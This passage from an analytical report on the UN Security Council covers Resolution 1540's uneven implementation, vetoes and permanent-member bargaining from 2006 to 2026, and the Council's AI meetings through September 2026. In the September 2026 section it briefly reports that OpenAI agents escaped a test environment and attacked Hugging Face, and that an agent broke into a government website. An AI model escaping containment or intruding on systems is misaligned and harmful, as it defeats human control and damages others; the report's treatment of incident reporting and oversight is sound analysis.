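Other states in the region have moved more slowly. In March 2026, according to UNODA, six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had export control laws, and Singapore had passed its own before the resolution was adopted. Costa Rica is at a much earlier stage. It held a first workshop on its action plan in August 2025 and a second, paid for by Germany, in April 2026. More than forty officials from nearly twenty ministries and institutions attended the second. Agreeing on a plan still leaves the laws to be passed,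 and the number of institutions involved explains much of the delay.

### Why most states move slowly

The most obvious cause is a lack of officials. The Stimson Center notes that states with small administrations must choose among overlapping demands from weapons treaties, UN resolutions and groups of exporting countries. A foreign ministry may have one person to answer all of them. By March 2026, 157 states had named a point of contact for Resolution 1540, but a named official may not have time for the work. When Stimson surveyed these officials in 2020, it reached 105 and heard back from 34. Many said that they found reporting difficult and were unsure of their role.

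Weapons of mass destruction are also a low priority for a government that has never had any and faces more immediate threats. The committee cannot easily help such a government decide where to start, because the resolution's requirements formally have equal weight and the experts have no mandate to rank them by risk. The Stimson Center found that in practice states do what they already care about or what a donor will pay for. It considers assistance more promising when it also brings economic benefits. Better customs checks, for example, can raise revenue as well as stop smuggling.

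It is hard to tell whether governments resent carrying out duties that others drafted, but resentment probably matters less than a lack of staff. India criticised the draft in 2004 but now runs an annual training course on the resolution with UNODA. In February 2026 it trained officials from nine countries, including Kenya, Mongolia and Viet Nam. The African Union endorsed the resolution in January 2013, and Africa's share of recorded measures rose by ten points between 2011 and 2016. The committee linked the increase to its closer work with African governments. But states with low scores in 2011 gained about twelve points on average regardless of region, so the African Union's endorsement may have made little difference.

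Finally, a government loses very little by doing nothing. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a state solely for failing to carry out Resolution 1540. The resolution also has no outside enforcer as strong as the Financial Action Task Force is for Resolution 1373. According to Stimson, the committee's experts may not approach a government unless something prompts them to.

The resolution's vague wording also makes it easier for states not to act. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider a technical guide that would show states what good controls look like. The committee published its first guide, on export controls, only after August 2025, and states do not have to follow it.

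### Arguments over the experts

The committee's group of up to nine experts writes the matrices, advises governments and speaks at workshops. The committee must approve each of the experts' proposals under its usual no-objection procedure, so a single committee member can block a proposal. Russia wants the experts to work under the committee's strict direction, while the United States has argued for less oversight.

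Council members raised the committee's work programme and vacant expert posts in August 2025. The argument continued at a briefing that November, when Russia objected to what it saw as attempts to expand the experts' role. The United States complained that one Council member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. The restriction matters because outside workshops are where the experts meet the officials who write the laws. The committee as a whole still took part in 26 such events in 2025, according to Security Council Report.

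By the annual briefing on 16 March 2026, the committee had approved, without objection, a work programme running to 31 January 2027, which Britain had submitted as vice-chair. Three of the nine expert posts were still empty, although in January the Secretary-General had appointed a Brazilian, Luiz Carlos de Faria, to coordinate the group. The committee had no chair because Council members had not agreed how to divide the year's committee chairs among themselves, so the American ambassador gave the briefing as that month's Council president. At the Costa Rican workshop at the end of April, an expert read a speech on behalf of Bahrain's ambassador, who was then the Council's president, so the committee may still have been without a chair.

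Money was also short. On 3 March UNODA met other UN bodies to discuss sharing the costs of their work on the resolution, and participants described increasing competition for donors' funds. The vacancies came at a bad time, since the experts had begun updating all 193 matrices for the 2027 review and had asked governments to send new information by the end of May.

### Would treaties have done as well?

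Defenders of the resolution answer these complaints by comparing it with what treaties achieved on their own. Before 2004, the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had different members and rules, and none covered everything in the resolution. The committee found in 2016 that even a state with laws for all the relevant treaties would often fall short of what paragraph 2 requires. The terrorism treaties, for example, generally require prosecutors to prove a terrorist motive, while the resolution covers anyone who makes or acquires the weapons.

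The best evidence for this reply is the ban on transporting chemical weapons, which the resolution requires states to pass but the Chemical Weapons Convention does not. The number of states with such a law rose from 50 in 2011 to 106 in 2016. Better research by the experts may explain part of the increase, but hardly all of it.

The treaties still seem to have prompted many of the new laws. The resolution sets identical duties for all three kinds of weapon, so if it were the main cause, states should have adopted about the same share of measures for each. Yet they had 74 per cent of the possible paragraph 2 measures for chemical weapons, compared with 61 per cent for nuclear and 62 per cent for biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly universal membership and a permanent organisation in The Hague that helps governments write their laws. The treaty banning biological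 weapons also requires national laws, but it has no comparable organisation. The figures for financing are high in good part because states were already passing laws against terrorist financing and money laundering for other reasons.

Resolution 1540 had the least effect where no treaty imposed the same obligation. No treaty on nuclear weapons or terrorism covers the missiles and other systems that deliver a nuclear weapon, so only the resolution obliges states to keep them from non-state actors. The committee found 40 states with a law on this in 2011 and 41 in 2016.

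## Vetoes and agreement among the permanent members, 2006–2026

Resolution 1540 took seven months, five of which the permanent members spent talking among themselves. Since then, the Council has passed harsh measures within days when the five already agreed on them and failed to pass much milder texts when they disagreed, and it has done both on North Korea.

### North Korea, from five days to a veto

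North Korea announced its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and on 14 October the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons and in nuclear and missile technology, banned the sale of luxury goods to it, and ordered states to freeze the assets of people connected with the weapons programmes. It also demanded that North Korea give up those programmes and carry out no more tests.

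Members had done much of the negotiating before the test. In July, the Council had unanimously condemned North Korea's launch of several missiles in Resolution 1695, and on 6 October it had warned against a nuclear test in a presidential statement. The remaining disagreements concerned enforcement. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006), Russia's representative called the negotiations tense and said that sanctions should not go on indefinitely. China voted for the resolution but said it did not approve of inspecting cargo to and from North Korea. Both countries could accept the resolution partly because the Council limited its measures to those under Article 41, which excludes force.

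Resolution 1718 also included the nuclear and missile control lists drawn up by groups of exporting states, which the Council had not been able to impose on all states in Resolution 1540. The lists caused unease even when applied to a single country. Argentina, an elected member, voted yes but said it did not intend to legislate on dual-use goods, a statement with no legal effect.

North Korea rejected the resolution in the same meeting and has since tested five more weapons. The Council unanimously tightened the sanctions after each test, though the time it took varied widely.

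| Nuclear test | Response | Time to adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | Resolution 1718 | 5 days |
| 25 May 2009 | Resolution 1874 | 18 days |
| 12 February 2013 | Resolution 2094 | 23 days |
| 6 January 2016 | Resolution 2270 | 56 days |
| 9 September 2016 | Resolution 2321 | 82 days |
| 3 September 2017 | Resolution 2375 | 8 days |

The two responses of 2016 took longest because the United States and China were bargaining over ordinary trade, especially North Korea's coal exports, most of which went to China. In September 2017 the United States dropped its demand for a complete oil embargo and got a vote in just over a week. The size of the danger does not explain these differences in speed, since North Korea's weapons were improving throughout.

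In December 2017, in Resolution 2397, the Council decided to restrict North Korea's petroleum imports further if the country launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea did so in March 2022. On 26 May, thirteen members voted for an American draft that would have cut the imports, but China and Russia vetoed it, their first vetoes on North Korea. The 2017 decision needed a new vote to take effect, and it could not oblige a permanent member to vote yes.

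### Chemical weapons in Syria and foreign fighters

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Russia and China had vetoed three drafts on the Syrian war since 2011, so a quick response from the Council seemed unlikely. The United States prepared air strikes, but on 14 September it agreed with Russia in Geneva that Syria, Russia's ally, would give up its chemical weapons under international supervision. The Council adopted Resolution 2118 unanimously on 27 September, 37 days after the attack and 13 days after the deal. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told the Council that the resolution was fully in keeping with the Geneva agreement (UN Security Council, 2013).

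To secure Russia's consent, the Council ordered Syria to cooperate with the inspectors without acting under Chapter VII. The United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2013) reports that the Council agreed to impose Chapter VII measures only if Syria failed to comply. Imposing them would have required another vote.

Syria began complying quickly. Inspectors started work by the 1 October deadline, and the last of its roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country in June 2014. Iraq had taken three years to reach the same point. The joint mission of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) finished in September 2014, though the destruction of production plants continued. But Syria had not declared everything. Investigators later found that its forces had dropped chlorine on several towns and had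 used sarin again in April 2017. When Western members proposed sanctions for the chlorine attacks in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them, and the Council never used the enforcement clause.

The permanent members agreed on Resolution 2178 (2014) without such a bargain. Islamic State, a jihadist group that had recruited thousands of foreigners, captured Mosul, Iraq, on 10 June 2014. In August the Council called on states to stop the flow of recruits. In early September the United States circulated a binding text on punishing people who travelled abroad for terrorism, and the Council adopted it unanimously on 24 September at a summit chaired by President Barack Obama. The Council's counter-terrorism directorate, CTED (2014), counted 104 co-sponsors, over half the UN's membership.

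All five permanent members had nationals fighting in Syria or Iraq and feared their return. The resolution extended duties that states already had under Resolution 1373, and again left terrorism undefined. But the permanent members agreed on little beyond punishing people who travelled to fight. In August 2020 the United States vetoed an Indonesian draft on prosecuting and rehabilitating foreign fighters because it did not call on states to take back their citizens. The other fourteen Council members supported the draft.

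### The climate draft of December 2021

The Council had debated climate change since 2007 without passing a resolution devoted to it. In 2020 Germany, then an elected member, prepared a draft with nine other members but never put it to a vote, because China, Russia and the United States strongly resisted. The American position changed when Joe Biden became president in 2021. Two elected members, Ireland and Niger, revived the German text after a debate on 23 September.

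The 2021 draft resolution on climate-related security risks would have imposed no duty on any government. In the version issued by the UN Security Council (2021), members ask the Secretary-General to build climate risks into his plans for preventing conflict and to report within two years, and they encourage peacekeeping missions to take account of those risks. The UN's account of the vote, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*, describes the Council as acting under Chapter VII, but the draft does not mention that chapter.

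Twelve members supported the idea from the start of the talks, while China, India and Russia opposed it, according to Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021). On 29 November the three sent nearly identical letters arguing that climate change should be handled under the UN's climate convention, where all 197 parties could take part. They thought it unfair for a small group to impose its view on everyone else. The next day a Russian diplomat, Dmitry Polyanskiy, warned that trying to bring in Chapter VII "might be very dangerous". The sponsors dropped a proposal for a UN special representative on climate risks, but the opponents did not change their position.

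The draft had 113 co-sponsors and received twelve votes on 13 December. Russia and India voted against it and China abstained, so Russia's veto alone defeated it. Niger's ambassador asked why the Council could not act on climate change when it had adopted a resolution on COVID-19. China said that environmental damage, food shortages and the unfair distribution of resources were more likely causes of conflict. India objected that the Council does not work by consensus or reflect the interests of developing countries.

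Russia's fear of coercion had no basis in the draft, but it was not absurd. The Council's powers have grown through practice, and a resolution linking climate change with peace would have helped anyone who later wanted to call climate change a threat to the peace. Kenya voted for the draft but did not co-sponsor it, citing the risks of passing such a text without broad agreement. According to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, France also did not co-sponsor because it worried that a veto would set back later discussion. The Swedish institute SIPRI judged that the draft's main purpose was symbolic and that the veto was predictable. On that view, the sponsors spent eleven weeks to put other governments' support on record.

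### Two drafts on weapons in outer space, 2024

The best precedent for a new technology such as AI is a dispute over weapons in orbit, because one permanent member accused another of developing a capability. In February 2024 the United States said that Russia was working on a nuclear weapon to attack satellites, which Russia denied. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, to which all five permanent members belong, already bans placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

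The United States and Japan circulated a draft on 14 March. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on Draft Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space* (2024), the negotiations went through two rounds of meetings and four versions of the text before China and Russia objected to the last version on 11 April. The published draft (UN Security Council, 2024) consists of reminders and appeals, and its only "decides" is the stock phrase that keeps the subject on the agenda. Members would have affirmed the treaty's ban and emphasised the need for further measures, including binding ones. The draft went beyond the treaty in one respect. The treaty forbids states to place such weapons in space, while the draft also called on them not to develop any specifically designed for orbit, which the United States had accused Russia of doing.

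Russia and China proposed an amendment calling on states to prevent the placement of weapons of any kind in space, and the use of force there, and to negotiate binding agreements. The speeches in the UN Security Council's *9616th meeting* (2024), on 24 April, show what divided the members:

- Russia's ambassador said that the ban on weapons of mass destruction had been in force for 57 years. In his view, the sponsors had singled it out to hide their unwillingness to ban other weapons in space.
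- China's ambassador agreed with what the draft said about the treaty but thought it dealt with only one aspect of the subject, which he said belonged in forums where all states can take part.
- Japan's ambassador replied that nobody could verify the broader ban that Russia and China wanted, and that it would not cover missiles fired from the ground, such as the one Russia used to destroy a satellite in 2021.
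- The American ambassador asked why a government that was keeping the rules would refuse to reaffirm them.

The amendment received seven votes, with seven against and Switzerland abstaining. Every member voted as it had in a General Assembly committee the previous October, on a resolution that contained the same paragraph. The Council then voted on the unamended draft. Thirteen members supported it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

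The veto had no effect on the treaty, as the American ambassador pointed out. It did trigger a General Assembly debate on 6 May, because since 2022 the Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto. The prospect of criticism there did not deter Russia.

Russia circulated its own draft on 30 April. The draft copied most of the text Russia had just vetoed and added the defeated amendment and a call to conclude a treaty as early as possible. On 20 May the Council again split seven to seven, with Switzerland abstaining. The draft was two votes short, so the British, French and American votes against it did not count as vetoes. The United Nations' *For Second Time Since Late April Security Council Fails to Adopt First-Ever* records the members' explanations. The American representative accused Russia of having launched a satellite four days earlier that was probably a weapon. The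 South Korean representative said that weapons in space were very difficult to define because many space systems have both civilian and military uses. Ecuador's representative, who had voted for all three texts, complained that the result had been known in advance.

Russia's reason for the veto was weak, because the narrow text would not have prevented anyone from negotiating a wider ban. The Western members had stronger reasons for doubting the wider ban, but they were also protecting their freedom to use space for military purposes. Neither side gave up anything by letting the other's text fail.

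### Vetoes that end existing bodies

No permanent member has vetoed the renewal of the 1540 Committee, but Russia has closed two other monitoring bodies by vetoing their renewal. From 2009, a panel of experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea for the Council's sanctions committee. The Council renewed the panel every year until 28 March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining. The panel closed on 30 April.

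Russia had asked for the sanctions themselves to expire after a year unless the Council renewed them, and the other members had refused. Russia also had a more immediate interest, because the panel had been looking into reports that North Korea was supplying it with weapons for its war in Ukraine, which would have broken sanctions that Russia had voted for.

The sanctions on North Korea remain in force, since the United States could veto their repeal. Governments still have all the duties that the Council has imposed since 2006, but its sanctions committee no longer has experts to check whether they comply. In October 2024 eleven countries, led by the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a separate monitoring team. It can publish evidence, but it lacks the UN's authority, and China and Russia do not recognise it.

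Russia had done the same over Syria. In August 2015 the Council unanimously created a joint body with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to identify who was behind chemical attacks there. In October 2017 Russia vetoed the body's renewal, two days before investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that April. Russia vetoed renewal twice more in November, and the investigation ended.

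### The snapback clause

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran found a way around the veto. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran limited its nuclear work in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Western governments feared that if Iran broke the agreement, Russia or China would veto any new sanctions. The Council endorsed the agreement in Resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015, six days after the parties had concluded it, and included a procedure known as snapback:

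1. A state that takes part in the agreement notifies the Council that another participant is seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council must vote within thirty days on a draft that would keep the sanctions relief in place. If no member submits one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. Unless the Council adopts that draft, the old sanctions return when the thirty days end.

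Under this clause, a permanent member can restore the sanctions by vetoing continued relief, and the others cannot stop it. Russia and China accepted this for one country, for about ten years, and for sanctions they had already approved. The clause was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

The United States was the first to try to use snapback, in August 2020, two years after leaving the JCPOA. Thirteen of the fifteen members objected that the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council's presidents took no action on its notification. The clause had removed the veto, but members could still dispute who was entitled to invoke it.

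France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had never formally left the agreement, sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and opened talks with the United States. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions relief, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). A week later a Russian and Chinese draft for a six-month delay also received four votes, with nine against and two abstentions. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September.

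Iran, Russia and China called the notification "null and void" (Security Council Report, 2025). They argued that the Europeans had sided with the United States after it left the JCPOA, had kept national sanctions they had promised to lift, and had not completed the dispute procedure that the agreement requires before snapback. Britain's ambassador answered that the Council had followed every step in Resolution 2231.

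The more serious argument concerned the dispute procedure. The Europeans had started it in January 2020 and maintained that they had exhausted it, but Russia and Iran denied this. The argument that the Europeans had lost their rights through their own breaches is harder to sustain, because the clause requires only that the complaining state be a participant. No court has ruled on either argument.

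The European Union and the United Kingdom reimposed their sanctions at once. Russia and China, which mattered more to Iran's economy, did not accept that the UN measures had returned, and on 18 October they joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired. Some analysts expected them to obstruct the committee and panel of experts that the restored resolutions provide for, which would be easy in a committee that works by consensus. Snapback therefore fixed the time to adoption at thirty days, but the time to compliance still depended on the states that had opposed restoring the measures.

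### Resolutions and vetoes by year

The Council numbers its resolutions consecutively, so the yearly totals follow from the numbers. The table also counts draft resolutions that at least one permanent member vetoed, but not vetoed amendments or drafts that failed for lack of nine votes.

| Year | Resolutions | Vetoed drafts | Year | Resolutions | Vetoed drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 87 | 2 | 2016 | 77 | 2 |
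| 2007 | 56 | 1 | 2017 | 61 | 6 |
| 2008 | 65 | 1 | 2018 | 54 | 3 |
| 2009 | 48 | 1 | 2019 | 52 | 3 |
| 2010 | 59 | 0 | 2020 | 57 | 3 |
| 2011 | 66 | 2 | 2021 | 57 | 1 |
| 2012 | 53 | 2 | 2022 | 54 | 4 |
| 2013 | 47 | 0 | 2023 | 50 | 5 |
| 2014 | 63 | 2 | 2024 | 46 | 7 |
| 2015 | 64 | 2 | 2025 | 44 | 2 |

The Council adopted 608 resolutions from 2006 to 2015 and 552 from 2016 to 2025, a fall of 9 per cent, while the number of vetoed drafts rose from 13 to 36. In 2026 it had adopted six more resolutions by 12 March, the date of Resolution 2817 on Iran.

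The Council is less paralysed than the veto count suggests, because 36 of the 49 vetoed drafts concerned Syria, Ukraine, or Israel and the Palestinians. But many of the adopted resolutions only extend peacekeeping missions and sanctions for another year, so the amount of new business has shrunk even though the total has stayed steady. The veto count also leaves out drafts that sponsors never brought to a vote, such as the German climate draft. Before August 2020, no permanent member had vetoed a draft in this period on a general subject rather than a particular country or conflict. Since then there have been three such vetoes, on foreign fighters, climate change and weapons in space.

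### Time to adoption compared

The table below covers the main cases except the later North Korean tests. The number of days depends on where the count begins. Resolution 2178 took 106 days from the fall of Mosul but only two or three weeks from the American draft. For failed drafts, the figure shows how long the sponsors waited before forcing a vote, so the Russian space draft's twenty days do not indicate speed.

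The Council adopted six of the texts within two weeks. In four of these cases, there was either no target or no permanent member willing to shield it. Of the other two, the five had already settled one in the talks with Iran, and on the other they gave way to an American threat against peacekeeping missions. Disagreement among the permanent members delayed three of the four texts that took a hundred days or more: Resolution 1540, the Gaza resolution and the COVID-19 resolution. The Gaza resolution followed ceasefire drafts that the United States had blocked. A quarrel between China and the United States over mentioning the World Health Organization delayed the COVID-19 resolution while the pandemic spread.

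| Text | Counted from | Time to adoption | Permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 660, Kuwait | Invasion, 2 August 1990 | Same day | All in favour |
| Resolution 661, embargo on Iraq | Invasion, 2 August 1990 | 4 days | All in favour |
| Resolution 687, disarmament of Iraq | End of fighting, 28 February 1991 | 34 days | All in favour |
| Resolution 1368, attacks on the United States | Attacks, 11 September 2001 | 1 day | All in favour |
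| Resolution 1373, terrorism | Attacks, 11 September 2001 | 17 days | All in favour |
| Resolution 1422, International Criminal Court | American veto, 30 June 2002 | 12 days | All in favour |
| Resolution 1540, weapons and non-state actors | Bush's speech, 23 September 2003 | 218 days | All in favour |
| Resolution 1566, terrorism | End of the Beslan siege, 3 September 2004 | 35 days | All in favour |
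| Resolution 1718, North Korea | Nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | 5 days | All in favour |
| Resolution 2118, Syria | Sarin attack, 21 August 2013 | 37 days | All in favour |
| Resolution 2177, Ebola | Request of 29 August 2014 | 20 days | All in favour |
| Resolution 2178, foreign fighters | Fall of Mosul, 10 June 2014 | 106 days | All in favour |
| Resolution 2231, Iran | Nuclear agreement, 14 July 2015 | 6 days | All in favour |
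| Resolution 2532, COVID-19 | UN call for a ceasefire, 23 March 2020 | 100 days | All in favour |
| Climate draft | Open debate, 23 September 2021 | Failed after 81 days | Russia against, China abstained |
| Resolution 2728, Gaza | Start of the war, 7 October 2023 | 170 days | United States abstained |
| American and Japanese space draft | First draft, 14 March 2024 | Failed after 41 days | Russia against, China abstained |
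| Russian space draft | First draft, 30 April 2024 | Failed after 20 days | France, United Kingdom and United States against |

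## Artificial intelligence before the Council, 2023–2026

By the end of November 2026, no member of the Security Council appears to have put a resolution on artificial intelligence (AI) to a vote. Since July 2023 the Council has discussed AI at five formal meetings and in one informal dialogue. Its presidency rotates monthly, and all six events took place because that month's president wanted them. A president can usually schedule a debate without much resistance, but a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

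The Council held the formal meetings under a standing agenda item, "Maintenance of international peace and security", which is broad enough for almost any theme. AI does not have its own agenda item.

### The British and American meetings, 2023–2024

Britain convened the Council's first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, with its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, in the chair. Cleverly wanted global governance of AI and warned that the technology could help states and non-state actors seek weapons. According to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023), Secretary-General Guterres backed calls for a new UN body modelled on the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and the aviation body sets technical standards, but the climate panel only assesses research.

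China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said AI must not become a "runaway horse" and wanted the UN to coordinate guiding principles. The American deputy ambassador warned governments against using AI to censor or repress people. Russia's speaker, Dmitry Polyanskiy, who had warned in 2021 against bringing Chapter VII into the climate draft, doubted that the subject belonged in the Council. He said AI needed a scientific discussion among experts, which could take several years and was already under way in specialised forums.

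The meeting produced no text, and the follow-up took place outside the Council. Guterres created a 39-member advisory body that year, and its work contributed to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence, so it resembles the climate panel, the weakest of the three models. The UN still has no AI body comparable to the IAEA.

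In between, Council members held informal Arria-formula meetings, at which the Council takes no decisions. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one on AI and hate speech in December 2023 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025).

The United States convened the second formal meeting on 19 December 2024 as the main event of its presidency, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. Guterres urged governments to set up the scientific panel and the dialogue quickly, and asked for new prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026. The invited scientists were less worried than he was, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024). Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk" and argued for free, open-source models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford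 University asked for public investment and a multilateral research institute.

At that point the United States presented itself as a leader of international cooperation on AI. It promoted its new network of national AI safety institutes, and Britain's deputy ambassador thanked the United States for the first General Assembly resolution on AI (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). France announced a summit in Paris for February 2025. China opposed rules written by a small number of countries. Russia accused Western governments of trying to dominate the field and opposed making AI a separate subject in the Council.

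The elected members mostly raised other concerns. Algeria, Guyana and Sierra Leone wanted developing countries to design the rules as equals and to get help building their AI capacity. Slovenia raised the use of AI in the war in Gaza. The Council again adopted nothing.

### The American reversal, September 2025

South Korea, an elected member, made an open debate on AI the main event of its Council presidency in September 2025. President Lee Jae Myung chaired the debate on 24 September, and states outside the Council could also speak. His government had asked speakers to address the Council's role in AI governance, among other topics.

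Guterres named four priorities for governments: human control over the use of force, coherent global regulation, protection against disinformation, and help for countries that lack AI capacity (Mishra, in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*). He repeated his call for a ban on weapons that operate without human control and wanted a binding instrument within a year.

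*UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegate, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI". Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president in the nine months since Blinken's meeting. At the same debate, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, called for formal measures to control military uses of AI.

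According to the Stimson Center, Russia argued that work in the Council would duplicate work elsewhere, such as in the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva and a new General Assembly mechanism on cybersecurity. China favoured a "people-centered approach" with accountability and a basis in international law. France supported discussion in the Council but wanted it to fit with other processes, including the AI summits, the latest of which it had hosted.

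Russia's point about duplication has some force, since several UN bodies already deal with parts of the subject. But none of them can impose a duty on a government, so binding rules from the Council would not have duplicated their work.

Elected members offered the most practical ideas. Slovenia proposed regular briefings on how AI affects peace and the situations on the Council's agenda. Guyana suggested using AI to monitor how states carry out resolutions and to support peacekeeping. Pakistan's defence minister said that his country's conflict with India that May was the first in which nuclear-armed states had used autonomous weapons against each other. Guyana and Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria did not want Africa to become a "lab rat" for new technology.

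This meeting also ended without a text. On 31 December 2025, the last day of its term, Slovenia issued a joint statement with the support of fellow members Denmark, France and Greece. According to the Stimson Center, the four states recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace, undertook to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate" and said that uses of AI must comply with international law. They took no position on who should govern AI.

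Stimson regards this ambiguity as useful because it lets members follow the subject without arguing over jurisdiction. It also shows how little support there was for anything stronger. Only four of the fifteen members put their names to the text, and France was the only permanent member among them. The text has no legal force and does not represent the Council's position.

### AI executives address the Council, September 2026

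France held the presidency in September 2026 and used it for two discussions of AI. The first, which it organised with Latvia on 2 September, was an informal interactive dialogue, a private format without official records. ABC Color's *Francia estrena su presidencia de la ONU con debate sobre IA* (2026) lists its subjects as monitoring ceasefires, peacekeeping and countering disinformation. These uses of AI help the Council with its existing work, so they divide members less than regulation does. The dialogue had no published outcome. On 11 September the Council adopted its presidential statement on terrorism after tense talks over the wording on new technology.

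On 23 September, during the annual gathering of world leaders in New York, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a formal Council briefing. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including the loss of human control. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. While the Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in June.

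France argued that AI was the Council's business because it makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses more accessible in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. A European diplomat gave a different reason in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, asking whether algorithms interacting with each other might one day start a war. The French argument has a stronger basis in the Council's record, since Resolution 1540 already treats the spread of biological and chemical weapons as a threat to the peace.

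Four guests briefed the members. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out what each one asked for:

- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared mechanism for reporting incidents, and agreements that promote ways of making AI safe by design.
- Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring what AI systems can do and how risky they are. He also asked for fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing warnings with governments and operators of critical infrastructure.
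- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, systems for evaluating AI and verifying commitments, and common testing standards with a notification system for serious incidents.
- Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, suggested that companies should have to share the full record of what their agents did. He also wanted wider use of open-source models, and he warned against making decisions out of fear.

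All four wanted better information about incidents, and in the press accounts none of them asks the Council for a binding decision. Amodei came closest when he said that misuse and loss of control were grave enough to be "important questions for the Security Council" (dpa-AFX (2026)).

His example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments could easily accept such a ban because it would change little in law. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons already forbids its members from developing them by any method, and Resolution 1540 covers non-state actors. Verification is the newer and harder part of his proposal, because governments would have to find out what a company's model can do before anyone misuses it.

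The companies could also benefit from their own proposals. Common standards could favour large developers that can afford the testing, and open-source models are the core of Hugging Face's business. This does not make the proposals bad, but the Council heard from only one independent expert that day.

### What the permanent members said in reply

Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was not a reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He cited President Trump, who had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". Kratsios still thought the Council should share best practices so that governments could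 build their own expertise, because "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly, in apparent reference to the United States. He promoted open-source AI and said that large technology companies should accept legal regulation and public oversight. He also called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation (Hürriyet Daily News (2026)). It is unclear from press reports whether he meant national or international mechanisms. Even if he meant only national ones, China had accepted that governments should prepare for AI emergencies, a position it shares with Britain and France.

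The Russian deputy ambassador said that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide on its own controls. Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that he wanted any dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Requiring inclusiveness and consensus would rule out a binding Council decision, because the Council has only fifteen members and decides by majority vote. The demand for an intergovernmental process may also have been a complaint about the guest list, which included three company heads.

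Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave it to technology companies to protect the public. He wanted governments to ensure that AI was safe, make companies more transparent and do more to prevent accidents. He also promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Barrot went furthest among the permanent members, urging states to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI.

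In these accounts, however, no permanent member proposed that the Council make the rules itself. France and Britain disagreed with the United States over whether the world needs an international framework, and both seemed to expect it to come from outside the Council. The meeting ended without a resolution or a statement.

### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States was more willing to deal with China bilaterally. Before Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the two governments had discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, Arab News reported on the day of the Council's briefing. On 25 September, the United States announced an AI incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence'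 dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

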